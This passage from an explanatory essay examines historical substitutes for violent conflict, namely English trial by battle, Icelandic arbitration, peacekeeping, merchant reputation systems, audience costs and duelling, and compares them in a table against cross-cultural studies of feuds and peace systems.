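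Because the parties expected the court to enforce the result, they could bargain over it beforehand. The historian M. J. Russell found 598 cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally committed themselves to fight in 226 of these, and the champions fought in only 123. Leeson's explanation is that once each side knew whom the other had hired, both could estimate the odds and settle without a fight. Godfrey and Juliana de Shobnall settled after the champions had already entered the arena. She received 20 shillings and took one acre at once, and he kept the rest of the disputed land until he died, when it would pass to her.

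The parties could also settle during a fight. In another case, a prior claimed land from a knight named Edward. After many blows the two champions sat down, each afraid to attack the other, and the prior agreed to let Edward keep the land for a yearly rent. The prior didn't know that Edward's champion had gone blind in the fight.

Russell's figures give only a rough idea of how often people settled disputes over land. As Leeson notes, 82 of the 123 fights were in criminal cases, and some of the fights that never took place may have been called off because somebody died or failed to appear. The cases also come from after 1179, when landholders could choose a jury instead, so those who chose battle may have been unusual.

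Leeson also argues that combat tended to give the land to whoever valued it more. Feudal land was hard to sell because lords and heirs often had to consent, so it mattered who got it in the first place. In his model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on champions. If the land is worth v₁ to one side and v₂ to the other, they together spend v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

For land worth 100 to the claimant and 60 to the holder, this comes to 37.5, and the claimant wins 62.5 percent of the time. In an ordinary auction the claimant would always win but would pay about 60. Leeson counts these payments as a social cost because whoever receives them has a reason to encourage false claims. Combat has a further cost because the holder, who values the land 40 less, wins 37.5 percent of the time, an average loss of 15. This brings combat's total cost to 52.5, compared with about 60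 for the auction. Combat has the lower total cost whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

This assumes that people who value land more can pay more for a champion, but a rich man may outspend a poor one even if he values the land less. Leeson replies that the law seems to have barred combat between people of very different status, and that litigants might have been able to borrow. The many settlements are a harder problem. Godfrey and Juliana could divide land and money between them on the day of the fight, which suggests that the feudal rules didn't stop opponents from trading with each other. If so, a coin toss might have been as good a starting point for their bargaining as combat.

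The end of trial by battle also fits the theory less well than it first appears. Most landholders chose a jury once they could. Leeson links this to the fading of the old consent rules in the last quarter of the twelfth century, which made combat unnecessary. But a landholder choosing how to defend his claim to his own land had little reason to care how easily other people could trade theirs. He may simply have trusted a jury of twelve local knights more than a hired fighter.

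### Iceland

Iceland had courts and detailed laws from about 930, but no king, sheriff or police. Each free farmer followed a chieftain. A man who won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, with whatever help he could find.

This seems to leave the weak with no protection. David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) describes a partial remedy, which was that an injured man owned his claim and could transfer it to someone stronger, who would prosecute the case and collect the payment. A chieftain might therefore value a claim that was worthless to a poor farmer. If the offender refused to pay, the court could make him an outlaw, whom anyone could then kill. Anyone who sheltered him also risked punishment.

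*Hrafnkel's Saga*, written in the thirteenth century and probably largely fiction, shows how such a transfer could work and how it could fail. The chieftain Hrafnkel kills a shepherd for riding his horse. The shepherd's father is too weak to sue, so he hands the case to his nephew Sam. At the national assembly, nobody will help Sam until two powerful brothers from the other side of the country lend him their men, who keep Hrafnkel away from the court. Hrafnkel is outlawed as a result. Sam and the brothers then surprise him at home, and Sam takes his farm but spares his life. Some years later, Hrafnkel gathers new followers, kills Sam's brother and takes the farm back. Sam asks the two brothers for help again, but they decline.

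The value of a transferred claim therefore depended on whether the man who took it on stayed interested in pursuing it. William Ian Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) describes a legal system in which a litigant's success depended heavily on how much support he could gather. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (2018) criticises writers who treat the chieftains as businesses competing for customers. A farmer could change chieftains, though normally only within his own quarter of the country. But only about 4,560 farmers had full rights, in a population of perhaps 60,000. Most people belonged to someone else's household and followed the chieftain its head had chosen.

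A court judgment could achieve very little between equals. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* describes a quarrel between the chieftains Einar Thorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla that began around 1157. Courts sentenced both men to three years' exile. Each then seized the other's property, and Einar burned Sturla's farm. Einar lost a battle to Sturla in 1171. The two most powerful chieftains in the country arbitrated the next year, and their decision ended the quarrel.

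Sigurðsson argues that arbitration of this kind settled almost all major disputes, and he gives it more weight than Miller does. The arbitrators were usually at least as powerful as the parties, and were often their friends or relatives. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, arbitrators could impose fines but couldn't take a man's land or chieftaincy or outlaw him. Because this limited the loser's losses, he had less to gain by fighting.

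A strong arbitrator could also restrain the winner. Around 1180, the wife of another opponent tried to gouge out one of Sturla's eyes. Sturla won the right to set his own compensation and demanded the equivalent of 240 cows. Jon Loptsson, then the most powerful man in Iceland, made him accept 30. To placate Sturla, Jon gave him gifts and fostered his son Snorri.

The system depended on enough powerful men not already being involved in a dispute. By the 1220s, about seven chieftains controlled the country. Any of them who arbitrated was likely to be a rival or ally of the parties, and nobody in Iceland was clearly stronger than all of them. Fighting grew worse, although Friedman calculates that its yearly death rate was only about as high as the American murder rate in the 1970s. He suggests that the concentration of power and Norwegian interference both contributed to the system's collapse.

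The chieftains turned to the king of Norway for support against one another. In return he made them his retainers, which gave him the right to judge disputes between them, and they gradually handed over their chieftaincies to him. In 1241, men acting for the king killed Snorri, by then a famous writer and one of the leading chieftains. By 1264 Iceland had submitted to Norway.

### Guarantees in civil wars

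An outside guarantor can protect both sides in a civil war while they disarm. Walter found that negotiations usually led to a lasting settlement if an outsider promised this protection, and almost always failed otherwise. In the compliance condition, the guarantor raises S for a government that attacks disarmed fighters, just when a higher r makes the attack tempting.

Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult cases, and that peace lasts longer when they are present. Simple comparisons may therefore understate what peacekeepers achieve, whereas they would exaggerate it if outsiders promised protection mainly where peace was already likely.

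A guarantee is worth little if the guarantor will leave when it suffers losses. Rwanda's government and rebels signed a peace agreement in 1993, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. In January 1994, an informant warned their commander that Hutu extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw. In April the genocide began, and Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to 270.

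### Honest enforcers and weak ones

An enforcer strong enough to protect the winner can also take the prize. The danger is greater if the enforcer earns more when there are more disputes. Leeson suggests that this was a disadvantage of auctioning disputed land, since judges who kept the proceeds could have encouraged baseless claims. Paying champions instead shifted the temptation to them, but they could not decide which cases went to trial.

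Icelandic arbitrators had a more personal reason to be fair. Sigurðsson notes that they might later have their own disputes judged by men they had judged. This worked among a few dozen chieftains of similar strength, but the king of Norway never had to submit to an Icelander's judgment. An arbitrator can also earn trust by ruling against his own side. When Christians and heathens at the assembly were close to civil war around the year 1000, both sides pledged to accept the decision of the Lawspeaker Thorgeir, a heathen. He ruled that everyone must be baptised, but let people go on eating horse meat and abandoning unwanted infants.

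A weaker enforcer is less likely to take over, and it can still be useful if other pressures provide most of the deterrence. In the running example, an enforcer who can impose a penalty of only 10 won't stop a loser who expects 30 from fighting, but it will stop one whose chance of winning has fallen to 0.3 and who therefore expects only 10. Weak enforcers can also combine. Six outsiders who each impose a penalty of 5 can deter the loser at even odds, but if one of them holds back, the loser gains 5 by fighting. Each outsider would like to leave the burden of punishing to the others, and each needs to know whom to punish and when. A public ruling and a trusted witness help provide that information, but they don't solve the free-rider problem.

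Governments often obey domestic courts that cannot force them to, so Staton and Moore question the usual contrast between anarchy among states and hierarchy within them. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings that incriminated him. Although he commanded the armed forces, he gave up the tapes, and he resigned two weeks after the ruling. Congress was already preparing to impeach him, so defying the Court would probably not have kept him in office.

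## Reputation and audience costs

As with Nixon's tapes, a party that defies the result of a conflict substitute can suffer even if nobody can force it to comply. It may damage its reputation, meaning what future partners infer from its past conduct. It may also face an audience cost, the penalty its own public imposes for breaking a public commitment. Both harms can add to S in the compliance condition.

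Reputation and audience costs can also favor opposite choices. Suppose a government agrees to let a court settle a border dispute, but also promises its voters that it will never give up land. If it loses the case and hands over the land, other governments learn that it keeps agreements, while its voters see a broken promise. In the running example, sanctions of 30 are enough to deter the loser of the coin toss from fighting. If its voters would impose a penalty of 25 for surrendering, accepting the result is worth −25 instead of 0, and deterring the loser from fighting takes sanctions of 55.

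### When future dealings deter a breach

Suppose breaking a bargain gains a party g now and costs it ℓ in every later dealing. With later dealings discounted by δ as before, the party does at least as well by keeping its word when

g ≤ δℓ/(1 − δ).

The loser of the yearly coin toss faced this condition, with g = 30 and ℓ = 18. The same two parties met every year in that example, but *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that reputation can also restrain merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice, provided they know how their partners have behaved.

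In the model, two merchants who trade honestly gain 1 each. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gains α, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A merchant who has cheated must let his next partner, whoever that is, cheat him before he returns to good standing.

Suppose α is 3 and β is 2. A merchant who cheats gains 2 today, because he gets 3 instead of 1, but loses 3 in his next trade, where he gets −2 instead of 1. He therefore stays honest if 3δ is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least two thirds. In general, δ must be at least (α − 1)/(1 + β). It must also be at least β/(1 + β), or a cheat would rather put off his punishment than accept it. With these numbers, the second minimum is also two thirds.

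The next merchant punishes the cheater partly because cheating someone who has to stay honest is profitable, and partly because he knows his own next partner will punish him if he doesn't.

### The law merchant

This arrangement fails if merchants know nothing about a stranger's past. A merchant who never meets the same partner twice can then cheat every time without later partners finding out, so in the model everyone cheats, however much they care about the future.

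Merchants at the fairs of Champagne, in northeastern France, faced a version of this problem in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Sellers often brought only samples and promised to deliver the goods later. By the time a buyer discovered that the goods were poor, the seller might be hundreds of miles away. Merchants took these disputes to judges who applied commercial customs known as the law merchant, but the judges had little power over someone who had left.

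Milgrom and colleagues explain how such a judge could still be useful. Before trading, a merchant pays the judge to check whether his partner has an unpaid judgment, and refuses to trade if he does. If the partner then cheats him, the merchant can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the check first. The judge orders the cheat to pay compensation and records his name if he doesn't. Requiring the check before a complaint gives merchants a reason to make it, even though most of the benefit goes to other people.

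The compensation must be high enough for the victim to complain and low enough for the cheat to pay. In the harshest case that Milgrom and colleagues work out, honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. A check costs a third, a complaint costs 3, and half of any compensation is lost before it reaches the victim. The judge makes the cheat pay 6, which cancels his gain. The victim receives 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. If the cheat refused to pay, nobody would deal with him again, and he would lose the net two thirds he earns from each later trade. With δ at 0.9, those trades are worth 6 to him today, so he is just willing to pay. If the judge demanded more, he would keep the money and give up future trade.

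The judge may be dishonest too. He could threaten to report an honest merchant as a debtor unless the merchant pays a bribe. Merchants do better to refuse if they expect that paying once would invite the same demand at every later fair, and the judge then loses their fees. In the harsh case above, this requires a δ of about 0.91 instead of 0.9. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real cheat's unpaid judgment. The cheat could offer the judge part of the money he expects to take from his next victim.

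The fairs may not have worked like this. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) concludes that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and imprisoned merchants caught cheating. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, enforcement at the fairs was closer to that of ordinary courts with bailiffs, and the model describes what a judge without bailiffs could achieve in principle.

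Reputation also deters cheating only within the area that the records cover. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small rival fair and return to Champagne with his reputation there intact.

### Threats made in public

Audience costs are penalties imposed by a leader's own public, so they don't require future partners to learn anything. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) uses them to explain how states in a crisis find out which of them is more willing to fight.

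In Fearon's model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who isn't ready for war can claim to be, but will want to give up before the penalty grows too large. Staying in the crisis is therefore evidence of resolve, much as staying in a roaring contest is evidence of a stag's strength. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such crises because voters can punish their leaders and foreign governments know it.

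The same penalty can cause a war. In the earlier game of Chicken, a fight is worth −10 to each side and giving up the prize is worth 0. If both leaders publicly promise to stand firm, and each would face an audience cost of 25 for backing down, each prefers fighting at −10 to giving way at −25. They then fight over a prize that neither thought worth a war. If only one leader has made the promise, the other gives way.

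### Do publics punish broken promises?

*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, explains why audience costs are hard to measure from past crises. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for an empty threat will avoid making one, so the empty threats that historians can study come mostly from leaders who expected little penalty.

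Surveys avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of an imaginary crisis. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked more than a thousand American adults about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. About a third disapproved of staying out and about half disapproved of the empty threat, a difference of 16 percentage points. The penalty was larger if the president had gone further before backing down. Researchers have since repeated the experiment in seven democracies, including India, Japan and Nigeria, with broadly similar results.

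Part of this penalty may be for threatening war at all, which some people dislike in a president. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), therefore added a version of the experiment in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Any drop in approval from staying out to carrying out the threat is punishment for belligerence, and any further drop from carrying it out to backing down is punishment for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiment exaggerates how much people care about inconsistency. Hawkish people mostly punished the broken threat, while dovish people mostly punished the threat itself.

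For conflict substitutes, whether people will hold a leader to a promise of restraint matters more than whether they will hold him to a threat. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* tested this with a scenario in which a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. He lost support, but less than when he threatened force and backed down. A promise to accept defeat in court is also a promise not to fight, so voters may punish a leader less for breaking it than for abandoning a threat.

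Audience costs also have to exceed the political damage from fighting. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured public approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. A president could make the penalty for backing down so high that fighting a war he would not win was politically better.

Historians and political scientists have had much more trouble finding audience costs in real crises. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched the crises since 1945 for one in which a public that opposed military action punished its leader for threatening force and not following through. They found no clear example. In *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had affected the outcome.

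According to Snyder and Borghard, leaders usually avoid committing themselves. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these are, and can later claim they meant a boycott. Publics also care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. In 1898, for example, the British government published its tough letters to France over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and seemed to have committed itself. But the public was already furious with France, so giving way would have hurt the prime minister politically even if he had published nothing.

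Snyder and Borghard count the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case in which the public did not punish its leader for backing down, although it should have been an easy case for audience cost theory. Britain issued an ultimatum, landed troops in Egypt, and then stopped under American pressure. Its prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned two months later, citing his health. Snyder and Borghard suspect that surveys exaggerate the penalty for backing down because respondents hear about little besides the broken threat. A real president can offer excuses, and they cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2009) in which audience costs were much smaller when the president said that new information had changed his mind.

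Snyder and Borghard also doubt that a foreign dictator understands how voters might punish a democratic leader. In a survey of 1,404 people, Americans who read about a crisis from the threatened country's side did expect such punishment, but people who live in a democracy may find this easier to imagine than dictators do.

Fearon's argument that leaders can create large audience costs simply by making a threat therefore has weak support outside surveys. There is much better evidence that the public punishes leaders who accept the loss of something it wanted to keep, whether or not they promised to keep it.

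### The duel of honour

From about 1500 to 1900, gentlemen in Europe, and later in America, risked their lives in duels that often began with a trivial remark. Duelling was illegal in most places. Economists have offered two main explanations for why sensible people took part, and in both a man fights because of what others will think if he doesn't.

*The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed, 2006) argues that duelling screened men for social capital, meaning the connections and standing they had built up in good society. Powerful patrons appointed most high officials but could seldom check whether those officials served them honestly. A man with a lot of social capital was a safer choice because he would lose it if he was caught cheating, but patrons couldn't easily see how much of it a man had.

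A duel could help to reveal how much a man's social standing is worth to him. Suppose each man values his life at 1,000, and a man who refuses a challenge loses his standing, which is worth 100 to someone who has spent years building it and 30 to a pretender. If the chance of dying in a duel is between 3 and 10 percent, the first man will fight and the pretender will refuse. Below 3 percent both will fight, and above 10 percent neither will.

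On this account, duels should be dangerous but not too dangerous. The result should depend more on luck than on skill, or a pretender who was a good shot could pass the test. The quarrel can be trivial, since it is only an occasion for the test. A gentleman has no reason to duel with a tradesman, who isn't a candidate for high office.

*The Deadliest of Games* (Kingston and Wright, 2010) argues that duellists were defending their credit. Planters in the American South owned land and slaves but were often deeply in debt to people who knew them personally, judged them by their character, and could demand repayment at short notice. If someone called a planter a liar and he let it pass, his creditors might all ask for their money at once, and he would have to sell his property for whatever he could get. According to Kingston and Wright, his creditors had little reason to object to a duel, because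 his credit was good if he survived, and if he died, his executor would sell the estate slowly and pay them.

Their account predicts duels among people who rely on their reputation to borrow, whether or not they want a government post. It also predicts that an insult matters more when it comes from someone of similar rank, whose opinion creditors would take seriously. The *New York Times* and the *Richmond Daily Dispatch* reported 130 duels between 1860 and 1865, 71 of which involved politicians, senior officers or other well-known men. This evidence is inconclusive because famous men could have been protecting either their careers or their credit, and newspapers had less interest in anyone else's duels.

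Estimates of how many duellists died vary widely. One puts the chance of death at 1 in 14, while Kingston and Wright guess that only about half survived. If the chance of death was one half, the men in the example would fight only if they stood to lose at least 500 by refusing, which is half the value of their lives. A planter with a family may have thought ruin was that bad, but a courtier hoping for a better post probably did not. The lower estimate fits the account of Allen and Reed, who also report that duels became less deadly over time.

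*Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford) adds that the danger of a duel can discourage people from insulting one another, so a fairly high death rate per duel may cause few deaths overall. But the institution stops working if duels are too deadly. The institution also depends on the public regarding a duel as a proper answer to slander.

### Why duelling ended at different times

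Duelling had nearly disappeared from Britain by about 1850. In the United States it faded in the North early in the nineteenth century but lasted much longer in the South. French and German gentlemen were still fighting duels in 1914, though French duels had by then become fairly safe.

Allen and Reed's theory suggests that duelling should end when governments stop relying on patronage. Britain began to choose its civil servants by examination in the 1850s, but by then its gentlemen had largely stopped duelling. Prussia had examined candidates for its higher civil service since the eighteenth century, but its army officers kept duelling until the First World War. Army careers may fit the theory better, since a Prussian regiment's officers voted on whom to admit.

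Kingston and Wright expect duelling to end when banks start to judge borrowers by their accounts instead of their character. This fits the contrast between the American North, where banks developed early, and the South. But *My Word Is My Bond*, a dissertation on honour and commerce in the South, finds that merchants there had begun to use credit ratings by mid-century, when Southerners were still duelling. Germany also had some of the world's largest banks by 1900. A further problem for both theories is that examinations, banks and stronger governments often arrived around the same time, so the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

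In England, according to The Victorian Web, public pressure did more than the law to end duelling. In 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of dishonesty over a bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament. Wellington fired wide, Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised, and nobody prosecuted either of them. Wellington thought the duel had put a stop to the slanders against him, but fifteen years later, fighting a duel would have damaged a prime minister's reputation.

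### Whatever rule the audience holds

An audience can make people keep the rules of a duel, but it can also make them fight one. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, disapproved of duelling on moral and religious grounds, and his eldest son had died in a duel in 1801. When Vice President Aaron Burr challenged him in 1804, Hamilton explained in a private statement why he would go anyway. He thought he could be useful in a future political crisis only if he conformed with "public prejudice in this particular". He planned to waste his first shot, but Burr killed him in the duel.

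The crowd at a duel among the Tiwi of northern Australia also expected the men to fight, but it had a rule for when the fight ended. An old man would accuse a young one of seducing one of his wives and throw spears at him. The young man could usually dodge them all, but the crowd disapproved if he made his elder look ridiculous. As Works in Progress describes, he would dodge for a few minutes and then let a spear graze his arm or thigh. When the crowd saw blood, it cheered and the duel was over. The arrangement kept most injuries small, but it favoured the old men. If a young man refused the duel or humiliated his accuser, the old man's allies might kill him.

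One person will struggle to change such a rule, because the first man to refuse a duel looks like a coward even to people who privately think duelling is foolish. Someone with authority can help by changing the rule for everyone at once. In 1843 a British officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel, and the government refused the widow a pension. The next year the army amended its regulations to declare that an honourable man could apologise for a wrong he had done, or accept an apology for one he had suffered. British officers soon stopped duelling. Duelling was also a crime in Germany, but an officer who refused a challenge could lose his commission.

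## Comparing the precedents

The table scores nine arrangements from the preceding sections on the five factors. A 2 means the factor clearly helped to keep the peace, a 1 means it partly helped, and a 0 means it was missing or made things worse. A high score for defection means a defector had little to gain. A question mark means researchers dispute the score or the evidence conflicts. Elections have two rows because they lasted in the United States and failed in Myanmar.

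| Precedent | Common knowledge of the rules | Loser's acceptance | Little gain from defecting | Third-party enforcement | Reputation and audience | How long it lasted and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-wins convention (speckled wood butterflies) | 1?: rivals may be able to tell who came first | 2?: the intruder left within seconds | 2?: other patches soon fell vacant | 0: none | 0: no sign that rivals remember cheats | Seen in 1976; later studies did not find it |
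| Icelandic courts and arbitration | 2: detailed laws, public assembly | 1: arbitrators limited the loser's losses | 0: a strong chieftain could ignore a sentence | 1: powerful arbitrators but no sheriff | 1: arbitrators might later face the men they had judged | About 330 years; a few chieftains gained most of the power, fought, and submitted to Norway |
| Judicial combat over land (England) | 2: the court set the rules and named the winner | 1?: many settled early, but the fight revealed little about the landholders | 2: a loser could not hide the land | 2: sheriff and king | 0: little sign of a role | About 110 years; most landholders chose juries once they could |
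| Duel of honour | 2?: printed codes, but several of them | 2: the quarrel ended whoever was hit | 1: seconds prevented cheating, but refusing was safer than fighting | 0: most states banned duels | 2: refusal ruined a man's standing | About 400 years; public opinion turned, for disputed reasons |
| Champion combat (Thyrea) | 0: no agreed test of victory | 0: both cities claimed to have won | 0: both armies were still intact | 0: none | 0: the audience had gone home | One day; a full battle |
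| Trench truces | 1: routines showed what each side expected | No winner or loser | 2?: a barrage gained no ground | 0: generals opposed the truces | 1: the same units met for weeks | Weeks or months; commanders ordered raids |
| International Court of Justice | 2: published rulings | 1?: incomplete compliance in about a third of cases | 1: little in minor cases, more when the loser holds the land | 0: permanent members of the Security Council can veto action | 1?: states may value a record of compliance | Since 1946; still in use |
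| American presidential elections | 2: fixed calendar, published count | 1: parties expect to win again, but Trump rejected the 2020 result | 2: the losing side does not control the army | 2: courts and state officials | 1?: voters may punish a leader who rejects a result, or reward him | Since the civil war that followed the 1860 election; still in use |
| Elections in Myanmar | 1: public count, disputed constitution | 0: the army saw little chance of winning later | 0: the losing side commanded the troops | 0: nobody could restrain the army | 0: relations with the West were already poor | One full term; a coup and civil war |

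Five of these arrangements lasted eighty years or more: the Icelandic courts, judicial combat, the duel of honour, the International Court and American elections. Common knowledge of the rules is the only factor that scores 2 in all five.

Enforcement and reputation seem able to replace each other. English landholders obeyed the result of a trial by combat because the sheriff enforced it, regardless of their neighbours' opinions. Duels were illegal, but gentlemen fought them to protect their reputations among other gentlemen. The compliance condition predicts this, since a penalty of 30 deters the loser equally well whoever imposes it. Clear rules are harder to replace, because neither a sheriff nor the public can punish a breach that nobody can identify.

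Clear rules do not keep a substitute for conflict stable when the loser is strong and nobody can punish it for defecting, as in Myanmar. Even when there is little to gain from defecting, the substitute can fail if someone who escapes the retaliation can order the breach, as in the trenches.

Five factors with three possible scores each give 243 combinations, so nine cases cannot show which are stable. Larger samples offer a partial check.

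### Feuds and judges

*Political and Psychological Correlates of Conflict Management* (Koch, Sodergren and Campbell, 1976) compares fifty pre-industrial societies from a standard list of 186. One researcher summarised how people in each society handled disputes, leaving out the society's name and political system. Two coders then classified the summaries separately and agreed on more than 90 percent of them. Mediators or judges usually settled disputes in 21 of the 25 societies with a strong government, but in only 8 of the 25 with a weak one. In the remaining societies, people usually negotiated with their opponents or fought them.

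Family ties could partly substitute for a government in containing disputes. Among politically independent communities, third parties usually settled disputes in 5 of the 7 where married couples lived with the wife's family, but in only 1 of the 11 where they lived with the husband's. Brothers who stay together can easily fight as a group, whereas brothers who marry into different households have relatives on both sides of many quarrels. With only 18 communities, this is tentative evidence that people may restrain their own side when harm to the other side would also hurt them.

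Ericksen and Horton studied 192 societies. According to the Broadstreet blog post *Revenge*, they found that kin groups took vengeance in 90 percent of them and that blood revenge was strongly associated with a lack of formal justice. This fits the idea that people threaten revenge when no court will protect them, but it doesn't show that courts end feuds, because a society already at peace may find it easier to set up courts.

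In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues report on 3,961 passages about 60 mostly non-industrial societies, which eight coders classified. They found third parties punishing offenders in about 94 percent of the societies, and victims punishing offenders themselves in about 67 percent. Punishment on behalf of the wider community was more common where work was more specialised and political organisation more developed, while punishment on behalf of relatives was more common where kinship organised more of social life.

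Much of the apparent conflict comes from the definitions. Ericksen and Horton count a man who kills his brother's murderer as carrying on a feud, and Garfield and colleagues count him as a third-party punisher. Even so, Garfield and colleagues found good evidence of punishment on behalf of kin in about 39 percent of the societies with third-party punishment, far below 90 percent. They required at least two confirmed passages per society, which may explain part of the gap.

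Garfield and colleagues also count gossip and ridicule as punishment, so we can't separate enforcement from reputation in their totals. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* separates the two and finds that damage to reputation is a more common punishment in egalitarian societies, while execution is moderately associated with social stratification. People seem to rely on reputation where nobody has the authority to punish more severely.

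But adding enforcement to reputation does not always make a substitute more stable. Broadstreet describes a model in which people can deter cheats by retaliating or refusing to deal with them. Outside enforcement helps people who refuse to deal with cheats, because it gives everyone another reason to behave. If people retaliate instead, the police punish them as well as the cheats, so victims retaliate less and cheating may increase at first. Before a new court can impose its own sanctions, it could therefore weaken the ones that already restrain a loser.

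### Peace between neighbouring groups

Disputes between groups are closer to the precedents that involve armies and states. *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021) identifies 16 "peace systems", clusters of neighbouring societies that don't make war on one another, and compares them with 30 societies drawn at random from the same standard list that Koch and colleagues used. The peace systems include the Iroquois Confederacy, the Nordic countries and ten tribes on Brazil's Upper Xingu river. Fry and colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on eight features that might promote peace.

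The peace systems scored higher on six of the eight features, including shared identity, economic and other interdependence, and leaders who promoted peace. Norms against war showed one of the largest differences, at 3.70 compared with 2.75. The two features most like a conflict substitute did not differ reliably between the groups. Peaceful methods of managing conflict scored 2.78 in the peace systems and 2.55 elsewhere, and institutions above the level of a single society scored 2.91 and 2.47. Fry and colleagues also used machine learning to rank thirteen variables by how well they separated the two groups. Norms against war ranked first, and councils and meetings for settling conflicts ranked last.

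This is only limited evidence that procedures matter much less than attitudes. Fry and colleagues chose the peace systems because their members did not fight one another, so norms against war are close to a restatement of the outcome. Most societies also have some peaceful way of managing conflict, so just having one can't explain much. Fry and colleagues warn that their small sample could hide a real difference. They also compiled a special bibliography for each peace system but used only standard sources for the comparison societies, so their coders may have had more to read about peaceful rituals in the peace systems.

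In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2024) doubts that some famously peaceful societies chose peace. The Semai of Malaysia, for example, live among stronger neighbours and have learned that fighting back gets them hurt. One Semai man said his people would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. Fry and colleagues count Malaysia's indigenous peoples, who include the Semai, among their peace systems. In terms of the compliance condition, the Semai may accept their losses mainly because r is low.

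Glowacki starts from conflicts of interest within each group. In societies without strong leaders, a few young men can ambush a neighbour at little risk and come home with cattle or a reputation for courage, but their whole group then faces the revenge attack. Peace therefore requires each group to restrain its own members. It also requires benefits from contact, shared norms, and some way to compensate victims. When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned a raid, men of the other age groups beat them with sticks until they gave it up.

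The table treats each party as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out whether a group can control its members. Glowacki describes a case in which Daasanach and Hamar elders made the rules of a peace public but could not enforce them. In August 2011, the elders held two peace meetings, buried weapons, and promised to punish anyone who broke the peace. At another meeting in early September, they argued over grazing land, and young Hamar men picked up their rifles. On 17 September, a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man at a shared watering hole. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder.

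Commentators on Glowacki's article disagreed about how much enforcement peace needs. *Evolution, culture, and the possibility of peace* (2024) supports him and stresses leaders and third-party mediation. *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are by default neutral rather than aggressive* (2024) objects that in his model people must either cooperate with outsiders or attack them, when many would rather do neither. If so, some arrangements may last because few people want to break them, as Gelman suspected of the trench truces. *The evolution of (intergroup) peace hinges on how we define groups* (2024) points out that the conclusions depend on what counts as a group and as peace.

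### What counts as restrained conflict

Darmangeat (2026), in *The war of concepts*, shows that definitions cause similar trouble for anyone counting restrained fights. He classifies group fights by whether they are meant to end a dispute and whether the two sides agreed on the terms beforehand. The terms must include what counts as victory, so armies that merely avoid certain weapons do not qualify. By this test, neither the trench truces nor the brawls on the India–China border count as agreed contests. Sparta and Argos agreed on almost everything else but did not specify what would count as victory.

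A fight can be restrained or meant to settle a dispute without being both. In the Andes, two halves of a village fight a yearly battle called the tinku, which is restrained but settles nothing; a death in it is supposed to bring a good harvest. In the *ganygarr* of northern Australia, clans agreed to end their quarrel with one great battle, but they allowed trickery and surprise. Defining conflict substitutes by their low violence therefore includes the tinku and excludes the *ganygarr*, while defining them by an agreed end to the dispute does the reverse. Darmangeat once classified the *ganygarr* as war but has since changed his mind.

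The Tiwi of northern Australia are hard to classify. Darmangeat notes that two leading scholars of war, Keith Otterbein and Douglas Fry, reached opposite conclusions about whether fighting between Tiwi groups was war, and that neither explained why. The coders for Koch and colleagues put the Tiwi among the societies that settle disputes by force and retaliation. But the Tiwi also held restrained spear duels, and one anthropologist saw a group of Tiwi men accept a mild punishment by defending themselves against spears without throwing any back.

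Darmangeat also finds that in most agreed battles it hardly mattered who won. The two sides fought, vented their anger and made up. Like a European duel, such a fight can end a quarrel but can't settle who gets a piece of land. Agreed fights can also create new grievances. Works in Progress reports that after club fights among the Ache of Paraguay, men with no previous enemies could turn against those they had seen hit a father or brother.

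### Why the lasting cases may mislead

Substitutes that last leave more evidence, especially if they have written rules. Suppose people try 100 substitutes with written rules and 100 without, and 20 of each kind last, so written rules make no difference to whether a substitute lasts. If historians learn about 18 of the lasting substitutes with written rules but only 2 of those without, 90 percent of the lasting cases they know will have written rules. This effect may partly explain the row of 2s for common knowledge in the table. The spoken rules of the Kamano and Tiwi duels are known only because outsiders happened to write them down.

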